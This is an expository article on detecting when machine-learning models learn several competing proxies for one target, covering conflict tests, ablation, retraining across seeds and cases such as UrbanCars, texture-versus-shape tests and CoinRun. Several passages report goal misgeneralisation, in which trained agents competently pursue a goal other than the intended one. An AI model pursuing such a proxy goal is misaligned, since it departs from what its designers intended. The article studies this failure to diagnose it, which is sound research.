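# Detecting when a model has learned several competing proxies for one target

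## What it means for a model to learn several proxies

A machine-learning model's training examples often don't determine which features it learns to use. For example, a model might be trained to sort photographs of birds into land birds and water birds, with most of the water birds photographed in front of water. It will sort the training photographs correctly if it uses the bird, and it will get nearly all of them right if it uses only the background, or the bird and background together. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses this as its running example because models trained on such photographs often rely on the background.

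The *target* is what the designers want the model to predict or pursue, here the kind of bird. A *cue* is a property of the input, such as colour or background, that the model can base its output on. A *proxy* is a cue, strategy or goal that agrees with the target on most training data but can differ from it on other inputs.

Data are *out-of-distribution* when they come from conditions that differ from those of the training data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that take spoken or written instructions, the training data pair task A with visual cue A and task B with visual cue B. An in-distribution test keeps those pairings, so a robot that ignores the instruction and infers the task from the scene will pass. The out-of-distribution test swaps them, pairing task A with cue B and task B with cue A. Each swapped input is a *conflict input*, meaning an input on which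 two proxies call for different outputs. Ordinary test sets contain few conflict inputs. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test data often carry the same accidental correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on those correlations can still score high on routine tests.

Several research communities study this under different names, and Delzer and Bender complain that they mostly cite their own work. The 2024 survey proposes a distinction between the terms. A "spurious correlation" is a link in the data between the target and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A "shortcut" appears when a model bases its decisions on such a link. "Clever Hans behaviour" means much the same, and is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners'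 faces. The stock example is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, and *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) applies the term to speech models that score well by exploiting unintended features of clinical recordings. All three terms presuppose that somebody has already decided which feature is the wrong one. "Proxy" does not, so it suits an investigator who does not yet know what the model has learned.

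Goals can be proxies too. *Goal misgeneralisation* is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that did so. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, despite repeated penalties. In CoinRun, a video game, agents rewarded for reaching a coin at the end of the level ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they do not count as goal misgeneralisation because the agent was no longer acting competently. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem formally. Suppose two goals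 make the same behaviour optimal in every training situation but diverge badly in some other situation. A training process that can return any capable agent that does well in training may then return one with the wrong goal.

### Variety across runs and variety within one model

"The model learned several proxies" can mean two things, which we can distinguish using a very small model. Let a be +1 if the background is water and −1 if it is land. Let b be +1 if the bird's bill has a shape typical of water birds and −1 if it has a shape typical of land birds. The model computes the score 2a + b and converts it into a probability of "water bird" with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 gives a probability of 50%.

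When both cues point to water, the score is 3 and the model is about 95% confident in "water bird". A duck on a lawn has a = −1 and b = +1, so the score is −1 and the model answers "land bird" with about 73% confidence, because the background outweighs the bill. Cropping out the background sets a = 0, which leaves only the bill, and the model answers "water bird" with about 73% confidence.

Suppose ten training runs on the same photographs produce five networks that score 3a and five that score 3b. Each network has learned one proxy, and the runs differ in which one. If all ten runs instead produce networks that score 2a + b, every network has learned both proxies and the runs don't differ. Retraining would therefore reveal variety in the first case but not in the second. Averaging over runs adds to the confusion because, on conflict inputs, the five-and-five collection follows the background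 half the time, as would a single model that switched between the cues.

Runs vary because of *underspecification*, which means that a training procedure can return many models that test equally well but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training procedures differing only in random seed can return models with different shortcuts. This result does not show how many shortcuts any one model contains. Observing that a model's behaviour is consistent with two goals does not show this either. Shah and colleagues note that several goals can fit the same behaviour, and their definition does not require the model to represent any of them.

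Both kinds of variety can appear in one toy task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, the arithmetic of a clock face with 59 hours. The networks placed the numbers on circles. Some then added the two angles (the "Clock" algorithm). Others found the midpoint of the two numbers' positions and worked out which slice of the disc it fell in (the "Pizza" algorithm). This second method works poorly when the numbers lie nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then near the centre. Small changes in settings or starting weights determined which algorithm a network learned. One Pizza network also ran several imperfect copies of its algorithm in parallel. It got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

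The number of methods a model has learned depends partly on how they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of one more abstract procedure. A more practical criterion for counting two proxies as distinct is whether they would give different answers on some input.

### Three ways to hold two cues

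Within one model, a and b can combine in at least three ways.

*Additive use* means that the model adds up the evidence from several cues on every input, as in the score 2a + b. *Conditional use* means that it uses different cues in different contexts. For example, its score might be 3a for bright photographs and 3b for dark ones. *Redundant use* means that either cue is enough alone, so removing one changes little. For example, the score might be 3a whenever the background is present and 3b only when it is missing.

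On ordinary test photographs, where a and b agree, each of these models produces a score of +3 or −3. They give the same answers with the same confidence, about 95%. A model that scores 3a and learned nothing about bills also matches them, so more test data of the same kind will not distinguish the four models.

Three other procedures might show that the model has learned several proxies. A conflict test uses inputs on which the cues point to different outputs. Clustering groups predictions that have similar *attribution maps*, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. *Ablation* removes or neutralises part of the network to see what changes. In a model this small, that means setting a or b to zero.

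| Model | Conflict test | Clustering on ordinary data | Confidence with a removed | Confidence with b removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only (3a) | a wins, 95% | one group, all a | 50% | 95% |
| Additive (2a + b) | a wins, 73% | one group, two parts a to one part b | 73% | 88% |
| Conditional | a wins in bright images, b in dark, 95% | two groups | 50% in bright images, 95% in dark | 95% in bright images, 50% in dark |
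| Redundant | a wins, 95% | one group, all a | 95% | 95% |

The conflict test can miss a second proxy that the model has learned. The additive model follows the background on every conflict input, and only its lower confidence shows that it also uses the bill. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, recommends taking a test set in which the cues no longer go together and labelling it by each cue in turn. According to the textbook, accuracy should be high for the cue the model learned and near chance for the rest. If all four combinations of a and b are equally common, the additive model scores 100% on background labels and 50% on bill labels, the same as a model that never learned bills. The redundant model gets the same scores, and its confidence does not drop on conflict inputs. The test does reveal that the conditional model uses both cues, provided the conflict photographs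 include both bright and dark ones.

*Dominance* is the share of conflict inputs, under stated conditions, on which the output follows a given proxy. *Reliance* is how much the output changes when one cue is changed and all else is held fixed. In the additive model, the background has 100% dominance, but flipping the background moves the score by 4 and flipping the bill moves it by 2, so the model relies on the background only twice as much as on the bill. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues for measuring reliance by suppressing one cue at a time instead of forcing a choice between cues. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, accept the distinction but add that different ways of suppressing cues damage the image unequally, which alone can make reliance look unequal.

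Clustering detects conditional use clearly but reveals little about redundancy. As long as every photograph has a background, the model never falls back on bills, so there is no second group to find. The result also depends on how the map assigns credit. A map that scores each cue by the effect of deleting it would give both cues a score of zero in the redundant model.

Single ablations have the same limitation. If a is removed from the redundant model, the model uses b instead, while removing b alone has no effect because the model was already using a. Confidence falls to 50% only when both are removed. Averages can also hide conditional use. If half the photographs are bright, removing the background cuts the conditional model's mean confidence to about 73%, the same as for the additive model, even though the additive model's predictions all weaken a little and half of the conditional model's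 collapse.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows two terms from the philosophy of causation to describe redundant causes. In *overdetermination*, two causes act together and either alone would have sufficed, as when two rocks hit a bottle at once. In *preemption*, one cause acts and keeps a backup cause from acting. Mueller expects single ablations to find the acting cause and miss the backup. This holds when the backup restores only part of the lost effect. In the two-cue model the backup restores all of it, so single ablations reveal neither cue.

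### The same arrangements in trained networks

Additive use has the broadest support. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that language models recall facts through several mechanisms. Each is too weak to produce the answer alone, but their contributions add up to produce it. Mueller judges that multiple causes in neural networks are more often additive than truly redundant.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) composed pictures of city cars and country cars, each with a background and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the car in 95% of training pictures. A standard network reached 97.6% accuracy on pictures with the same mix as the training set. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background didn't match the car, by 11.2 when only the object didn't, and by 69.2 when neither did. The last drop left accuracy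 at about 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network was using both proxies. Redundancy, with each cue making up for the other, could explain why the combined drop was so much larger, but so could simple addition. If the network gave the car, background and object equal weight, it would be right when at least one cue matched the car and wrong when neither did.

*MiMu* (2025) reports a related pattern in which a network trained with both background and watermark cues relied less on the background than a network trained with only the background cue.

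The best-documented redundancy is between components rather than proxies. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads (components that move information between word positions) help to write the name. The model's preference for the right name starts at 2.57, and removing all three heads lowers it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component when units are measured one at a time in the intact model.

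*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different interpretation from a takeover. It finds that seven of the heads involved in this task already counteract the main heads before any are removed. The backups do the same job as the heads they replace, so the case shows that an ablation can miss redundancy without showing that models often keep a complete second proxy in reserve.

A maze-solving agent is a well-studied candidate for conditional use. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Across about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, three distances involving the cheese predicted the agent's choice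 with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts. That may be so, but additive use could produce much the same statistics if the agent combined a steady pull towards the corner with a pull towards the cheese that weakened with distance.

Architecture seems to influence how a model combines proxies. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept a network at least 90% as confident as it was on the full photograph. They then deleted patches from those sets. Swin-T, a transformer, had on average about 7,270 reduced sets per photograph that preserved at least half its confidence, while VGG19, an older convolutional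 network, had about 330. The transformer built its decision from many patches that each added something, whereas convolutional networks tended to need fewer patches and could rely on any of several combinations. These patterns resemble additive and redundant use of proxies, although image patches are not themselves proxies.

### Which proxy wins when conditions change

Suppose the bird-sorting program is used in a city park where the ducks sit on lawns. The additive model misclassifies every duck with 73% confidence, which a careful operator might notice. The redundant model misclassifies every duck with 95% confidence. The conditional model misclassifies ducks in bright photographs but not in dark ones.

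If someone instead crops out the backgrounds, the redundant model performs as before, the additive model stays right but is less confident, and the conditional model has to guess on every bright picture. If the camera moves to a night-time site, only the conditional model changes, from using mostly backgrounds to using only bills. The switch would not show in its accuracy until the two cues disagreed.

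Even in the additive model, the background outweighs the bill only when the background is as clear as those in the test. In fog, the background feature *a* might have a strength of 0.4 instead of 1. The duck on the lawn would then score −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, and the model would follow the bill with about 55% confidence.

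## Testing the model where the proxies disagree

In the fog example, a different cue determined the model's output because one cue had become fainter, even though the model itself had not changed. An investigator can therefore learn very little from a single input on which the cues conflict. A useful test needs many inputs on which the cues vary separately, and someone has to decide beforehand which cues to vary.

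### Building the inputs

Counting how often each class appears with each background, object or colour in the training data can reveal candidate proxies. *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024) describes several image sets in this way. In Waterbirds, the standard set of bird photographs, 95% of the images in each class have the matching background. In a set of photographs of people, everyday objects appear much more often with men than with women.

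Counting only works for properties that somebody has labelled, so other candidates have to come from knowledge of the task or from the model's own errors. Li and colleagues mention COVID-19 classifiers that did much worse once hospital tags disappeared from the X-rays, and a radiologist could have suggested those tags as a candidate. To use the model's errors, Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, had software caption the pictures that a network got wrong or only just right, caption those it classified most confidently, and compare the captions. On UrbanCars, the pictures of city and country cars that Li and colleagues composed, this identified both the background and the second object. On bird photographs with an added watermark, one run found the watermark only after Alavi had retrained the network to ignore the background, so this kind of search can miss a weak cue while the network still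 relies on a stronger one.

The next step is to test the model on every combination of cues. UrbanCars has two car types, two kinds of background and two kinds of second object, which makes eight combinations. The background and the second object both match the car in 90.25% of training pictures, and neither matches in 0.25%. A test set with the same mix would have very few pictures in which both cues conflict with the car. Li and colleagues made all eight combinations equally common in their test set.

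Some inputs should lack a cue altogether, because a model with redundant cues uses its backup cue only when the main one is gone. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, made such inputs for UrbanCars with the data set's own cut-and-paste procedure, removing or replacing only one cue and keeping the car in place. They measured how far the score for the network's original answer fell, whether or not the answer changed.

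Wang and Lu discarded pairs where the removal had failed, altered the rest of the picture or left conspicuous artefacts. They also discarded pairs where the score barely moved, which made sense because they wanted to follow a cue's influence through the network's layers. An estimate of average reliance should include those pairs, because dropping them inflates the average.

Conflict inputs show which cue dominates, and matched pairs that differ in one cue show how much the model relies on that cue. Measuring the *interaction* between two cues requires four versions of each input: intact, without the first cue, without the second, and without both. The interaction is the drop in score from removing both cues, minus the sum of the drops from removing each one separately. In a model that scores 2a + b, removing a lowers the score by 2, removing b lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by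 3, so the interaction is zero. In the redundant model, removing either cue alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 3, so the interaction is 3. The conditional model has no interaction between a and b within bright photographs or within dark ones, but the effects of the cues change with brightness, so the test has to vary brightness too.

Scores matter here because a model's answer can stay the same when the evidence behind it changes. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with eight artificial cues, including a tint and a border. Changing one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed answers revealed none of the cues in three of five runs, whereas measuring changes in score revealed all eight.

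### A pooled share can hide conditional use

Suppose cue A wins 95 of 100 conflicts in bright images and 15 of 100 in dark ones.

| Images | Conflicts | Cue A wins | Share | Sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 100 | 95 | 95% | about 4 points |
| Dark | 100 | 15 | 15% | about 7 points |
| Pooled | 200 | 110 | 55% | about 7 points |

A nearly always wins in bright images and usually loses in dark ones, and the 80-point gap is about ten times its sampling error. Someone who saw only the pooled row might conclude that the model has no settled preference, because the pooled figure is close to a tie and 50% is within its sampling error. The pooled share also depends on the mix of images. For the same model, it would be 87% if 90% of the conflicts were bright and 23% if 10% were.

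The standard error of a share p from n independent inputs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and doubling it gives the usual 95% margin. A 70% share from 200 inputs is therefore uncertain by about 6 points either way, and halving that margin takes 800 inputs. Test inputs can easily fail to be independent. For example, 200 pictures made by pasting 20 birds onto 10 backgrounds contain only 20 different birds, so the real uncertainty may be much larger than the formula gives.

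The split between bright and dark suggests conditional use, but darkness might instead make cue A fainter, as fog did to the background in the additive model. Flipping the background in a dark image distinguishes the two explanations. At a strength of 0.4, the flip changes the additive model's score by 1.6 but does not affect the score of a model that ignores backgrounds in the dark.

### UrbanCars and the Whac-A-Mole result

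According to the supplement by Li and colleagues, the UrbanCars test set has 500 pictures, or about 125 for each combination of matching and non-matching cues. The standard network's accuracy with one cue mismatched therefore has a sampling error of six or seven points. Its accuracy drops by 15.3 points when the background is mismatched and by 11.2 points when the second object is, and the difference is too small to rank the two cues.

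The much larger drop when neither cue matched could mean that the network added the cues together or that it used one only as a backup. Alavi's test on cat and dog images with four artificial cues makes addition more plausible. The sum of the score changes from flipping each cue alone almost perfectly predicted accuracy when cues were flipped together (R² = 0.996). Accuracy changes only when a score crosses zero, so cues can appear to interact strongly in accuracy even when their effects on the score are almost additive.

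Li and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts. One method rebalanced the training data using labels for the background, the second object, or both.

| Training data | Accuracy on the usual mix | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Rebalanced by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Rebalanced by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
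| Rebalanced by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Rebalancing the training data by object stopped a mismatched object from lowering accuracy, but it nearly quadrupled the accuracy drop from a mismatched background. Li and colleagues call this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, in which mitigating one shortcut increases reliance on another. Rebalancing by both object and background avoided this problem but greatly reduced accuracy, probably because the rarest combination has only 10 training pictures per car type.

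Alavi's analysis suggests another explanation for the larger loss. Suppose a network gives the car a weight of 1, the background 1.5 and the object 1. When only the background is wrong, the score for the right answer is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the network is correct. If training removes the object's weight and changes nothing else, the score becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network is wrong. It fails because the object, which happened to favor the right answer, no longer offsets the background, whose weight is unchanged.

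Alavi proved that this happens in a simplified linear model. Making a cue random in training removes its weight and leaves the relative weights of the other cues unchanged. Performance on the worst combination of cues never declines, but it can decline on a combination where the removed cue had been helping. Li and colleagues' figures fit this account. After rebalancing by object, the losses with a matching and a non-matching object are nearly equal (60.2 and 62.4 points), as expected if the object no longer counts. Both lie between the original losses of 15.3 and 69.2, as expected if the background kept its old weight. The network may have come to weigh the background more heavily, but the results do not establish this. Comparing how much the score changes when only the background flips, before and after rebalancing, would show whether it did.

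The same effect appeared in Alavi's bird photographs with watermarks. Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training on random watermarks lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. But accuracy on the worst combination rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds and to 85.8% with random watermarks. Randomising both cues raised it to 98.2%. An investigator who tested only one cue at a time would have seen the losses but not the larger gain on the worst combination.

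*MiMu* varies the training data. Using ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, it trains separate networks on pictures with objects only, with backgrounds, with watermarks, with both, and with backgrounds and two watermarks. On test pictures with misleading cues, the object-only network did best overall, followed by the watermark network, the networks trained with both cues, and the background network. *MiMu* therefore calls backgrounds a strong shortcut and watermarks a weak one.

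That comparison measures what different training sets produce, so it can't show how one network combines the two cues. An intermediate result could come from adding the cues, switching between them or learning each less well. The test sets may not separate the cues either. All three derive from a set in which every object already stands on a random background. If the watermark test keeps those backgrounds, it changes both cues at once, which would explain why a large vision transformer scored about the same on the watermark test (73.6%) as on the test that randomised both cues (74.2%).

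### What the CoinRun agents had learned

For an agent that pursues goals, a conflict input is a situation where the goals lead to different places. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin gave 10 points, and nothing else gave any. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach, and the agents generally ran past it while still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

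An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin by accident. Their trained agents missed the coin less often than this baseline implied, which a count of missed coins alone would not have shown. The coin therefore seems to have still had some influence on behaviour, even in agents whose training never required them to distinguish it from the end of the level.

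Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, greatly reduced the failure. This shows that a little contrary evidence was enough to make the coin worth learning. The result is weaker evidence about the original agents, because the new ones are different networks, trained differently.

How far the object moves also seems to matter. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top-right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. When the cheese moves only a little, going to the corner is still a good strategy, but when a coin can be anywhere in the level, going right sometimes fails completely.

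The CoinRun system has an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images in a small factorial design that varied the stage of the level and whether a coin was visible. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

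The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. An actor that shared the critic's proxy should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before it. (The true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 2.6%.) So in a single training run, the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall. Ordinary levels could not have separated these two proxies, because moving right leads to the wall.

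Proxies for goals can also disagree without any object being moved. In a game called Keys and Chests, the agent scored only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

### Colour, shape and a cue nobody had listed

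Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. The sampling error is about 6 points, too small to explain the preference in this test. This suggests that the agent had learned the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in the game. It shrinks its picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The two yellows also differed slightly in shade. They built a simpler maze without these flaws, which cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They eventually trained more than 1,000 agents.

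In the first experiment, 100 agents that differed only in random seed each played 1,000 test mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that an agent heading for the yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in as few as 80% of trials indicated a full preference. By this measure, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before.

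When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A general preference for yellow can't explain that. The researchers propose that the difference comes from the image format. An agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line by checking either. An agent that checks only the red grid can't see a green line and goes to the gem. One that checks the green grid can see both objects, so its choice of the line suggests that shape had some influence after all.

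When agents chose between a red line and a green line against black backgrounds, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between those two lines predicted its choice between the red line and the yellow gem fairly well, with an R² of 0.56. Colour channels therefore explain a good part of the behaviour, but far from all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for lines combined with a weaker one for green.

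The original test fairly compared two cues that people notice. The agents had been using a third, which depends on how computers store pictures. The 89% figure correctly described what the agent did with a red line and a yellow gem, but the conclusion that colour beats shape did not hold when the colour changed.

### The dispute over texture and shape

The best-known conflict test in machine vision has had similar trouble. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. They first removed texture by using silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but that could have been because the networks had never seen drawings.

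They therefore made 1,280 images in which shape and texture indicated different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time. After training on pictures whose textures came from random paintings, the same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

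Later work found several problems with the images. One is that the texture fills the background as well as the object, so each image may contain more texture than shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested this by fading the background to white and then gradually restoring it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount of background texture, so its 77.9% depends on how much of that texture the experimenter included.

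Many of the images are also hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues noted. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to name the shapes and textures in them. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. Convolutional networks that could choose from all their labels named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With a short list of permitted answers, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. For the same images, the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers was therefore 16% with all labels and 40% with the short list.

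Kim and colleagues also object to the shape share itself. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape share as one that gets 80% and 20% right, although the second is far more sensitive to both. A network's shape share may also rise only because it has become worse at textures.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* measured reliance on each cue by suppressing cues instead of making them conflict. Smoothing the image reduced texture, shuffling the pieces of a 3-by-3 grid disrupted global shape, and shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, meaning the contours of parts. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed, 83% with global shape suppressed and 28% with local shape suppressed. People kept 98%, 97% and 76%. With a modern training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% when local shape was suppressed.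 On this evidence, older networks relied mostly on local shape, and much of that reliance came from how they were trained.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues raised the problem that the two methods suppress their cues by unequal amounts. In the 2025 paper's measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture signal, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal. The 80% and the 28% therefore cannot serve as a ranking until somebody matches the amounts of suppression. Shuffling also creates block edges that no photograph contains.

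Kim and colleagues built a replacement set of 6,000 images that show either a shape or a texture, and checked that people could recognise both. Convolutional networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, so they can use either cue alone. But the shapes come from objects such as clocks and the textures from things such as strawberries, so the results don't show which cue a network uses when one object has both.

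The findings are more compatible than the titles suggest. A network can follow texture in a heavily textured image and still lose little accuracy on smoothed versions of ordinary photographs, provided local shape is enough to identify the object. The 2018 test measured which cue dominated in one unusual set of images, while the 2025 test measured how much networks relied on each cue in ordinary photographs, with the cues suppressed by unequal amounts. Neither test supports a general claim that these networks "use texture" or "use shape".

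### Where the procedure fails

The most serious failure is missing a cue that nobody listed. Li and colleagues found such a cue in ImageNet, years after it had become the field's standard benchmark. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of its validation pictures of cartons do. The ordinary test showed only that ResNet-50 was poor at recognizing cartons. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation picture, the model's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The watermark affected all the other models they tested to some degree, including some trained on hundreds of millions of web images.

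A model can score perfectly on a conflict test and still rely on an unlisted cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that these tests confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing those shortcuts can push it towards unknown ones. A partial check is to compare the model's scores on inputs that agree on the target and on every listed cue. If the scores still differ widely, something is missing from the list. If they don't, the model may still use an unlisted cue that stayed constant throughout the test set.

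An edited input can mislead if the edit fails to change the cue, because a cue the model uses will then appear irrelevant. When Alavi used generative software to replace backgrounds, the edits almost never damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check changed the background to the other type. An edit can also change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the cue. Comparing it with a placebo of the same kind, such as replacing one water background with another, controls for this. The first version of Alavi's test instead compared edits with ordinary changes such as crops and mirror images, and it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos as real cues. Comparing edits with placebos removed all ten errors, although Alavi introduced that comparison after seeing the problem.

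Testing too few contexts is harder to fix, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Four cues that can each be matching, opposing or absent make 81 combinations, and testing them in bright and dark images makes 162. At 200 inputs each, that is 32,400 inputs. Changing at most two cues at a time cuts the 162 combinations to 66. This is enough if the model just adds up its cues, as Alavi's cat-and-dog networks nearly did, but it will miss a backup that takes over only when three cues are absent. Even testing all 162 combinations will not reveal a switch that depends on something the test never varied.

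## Retraining to find other solutions the data allow

A conflict test varies only the cues that someone thought to list, but retraining can reveal others. If two models trained on the same data do equally well on the ordinary test but answer some new input differently, they treat some property of that input differently. An investigator can then look for that property without having guessed it beforehand.

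### Changing only the random seed

The simplest method is to repeat training from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The investigator confirms that the resulting models score about the same on ordinary test data, then compares them on stress tests. These tests use inputs, such as conflict inputs, that are altered or chosen to expose differences the ordinary test can't.

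D'Amour and colleagues used this method on image, medical and language models. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation across copies of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With 50,000 test pictures, sampling error explains only about 0.2 points of that spread, so the copies had learned different things. Thirty copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images, also varied more in accuracy under some distortions than on ordinary pictures. But pixelation doesn't set two known cues against each other, so these results don't show which proxies the copies used.

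The medical tests came closer to identifying a cue that the networks relied on. Networks that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina differed more from one another when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data. In another test, 15 networks (five random seeds for each of three designs) predicted acute kidney injury from health records. D'Amour and colleagues changed only the time of day and the choice of blood tests in the records, both of which partly reflect hospital routine. The networks reversed some of their decisions, and the reversed decisions differed between networks.

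For language, the researchers used BERT, an early Google model that first learns from general text (pretraining) and then trains more briefly on a particular task (fine-tuning). They pretrained it five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The models did their tasks about equally well but differed in how strongly they associated occupations with one gender, and the pretraining seed accounted for part of the difference.

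The clearest case of competing proxies comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. On ordinary examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models agreed on 93.1% of answers on average. The paper then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that only checks whether the sentences share their words will wrongly answer that the first implies the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, and guessing would give 50%.

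A model that scored 0% relied entirely on word overlap for these inputs. The best model got a third of them wrong, so it probably still used word overlap too. It may have combined overlap with word order, or used each for different sentences, but we can't tell which from its accuracy alone.

The models varied this much on only one of six categories of test sentence. Agreement on the other five doesn't rule out proxies that every run learned. D'Amour and colleagues similarly point out that changing only the seed understates the range of solutions a training procedure allows.

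### How many runs

If a kind of solution appears in a share q of runs, the chance that it appears in none of n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. So if twenty runs all behave alike, another solution could still appear in as many as 14% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

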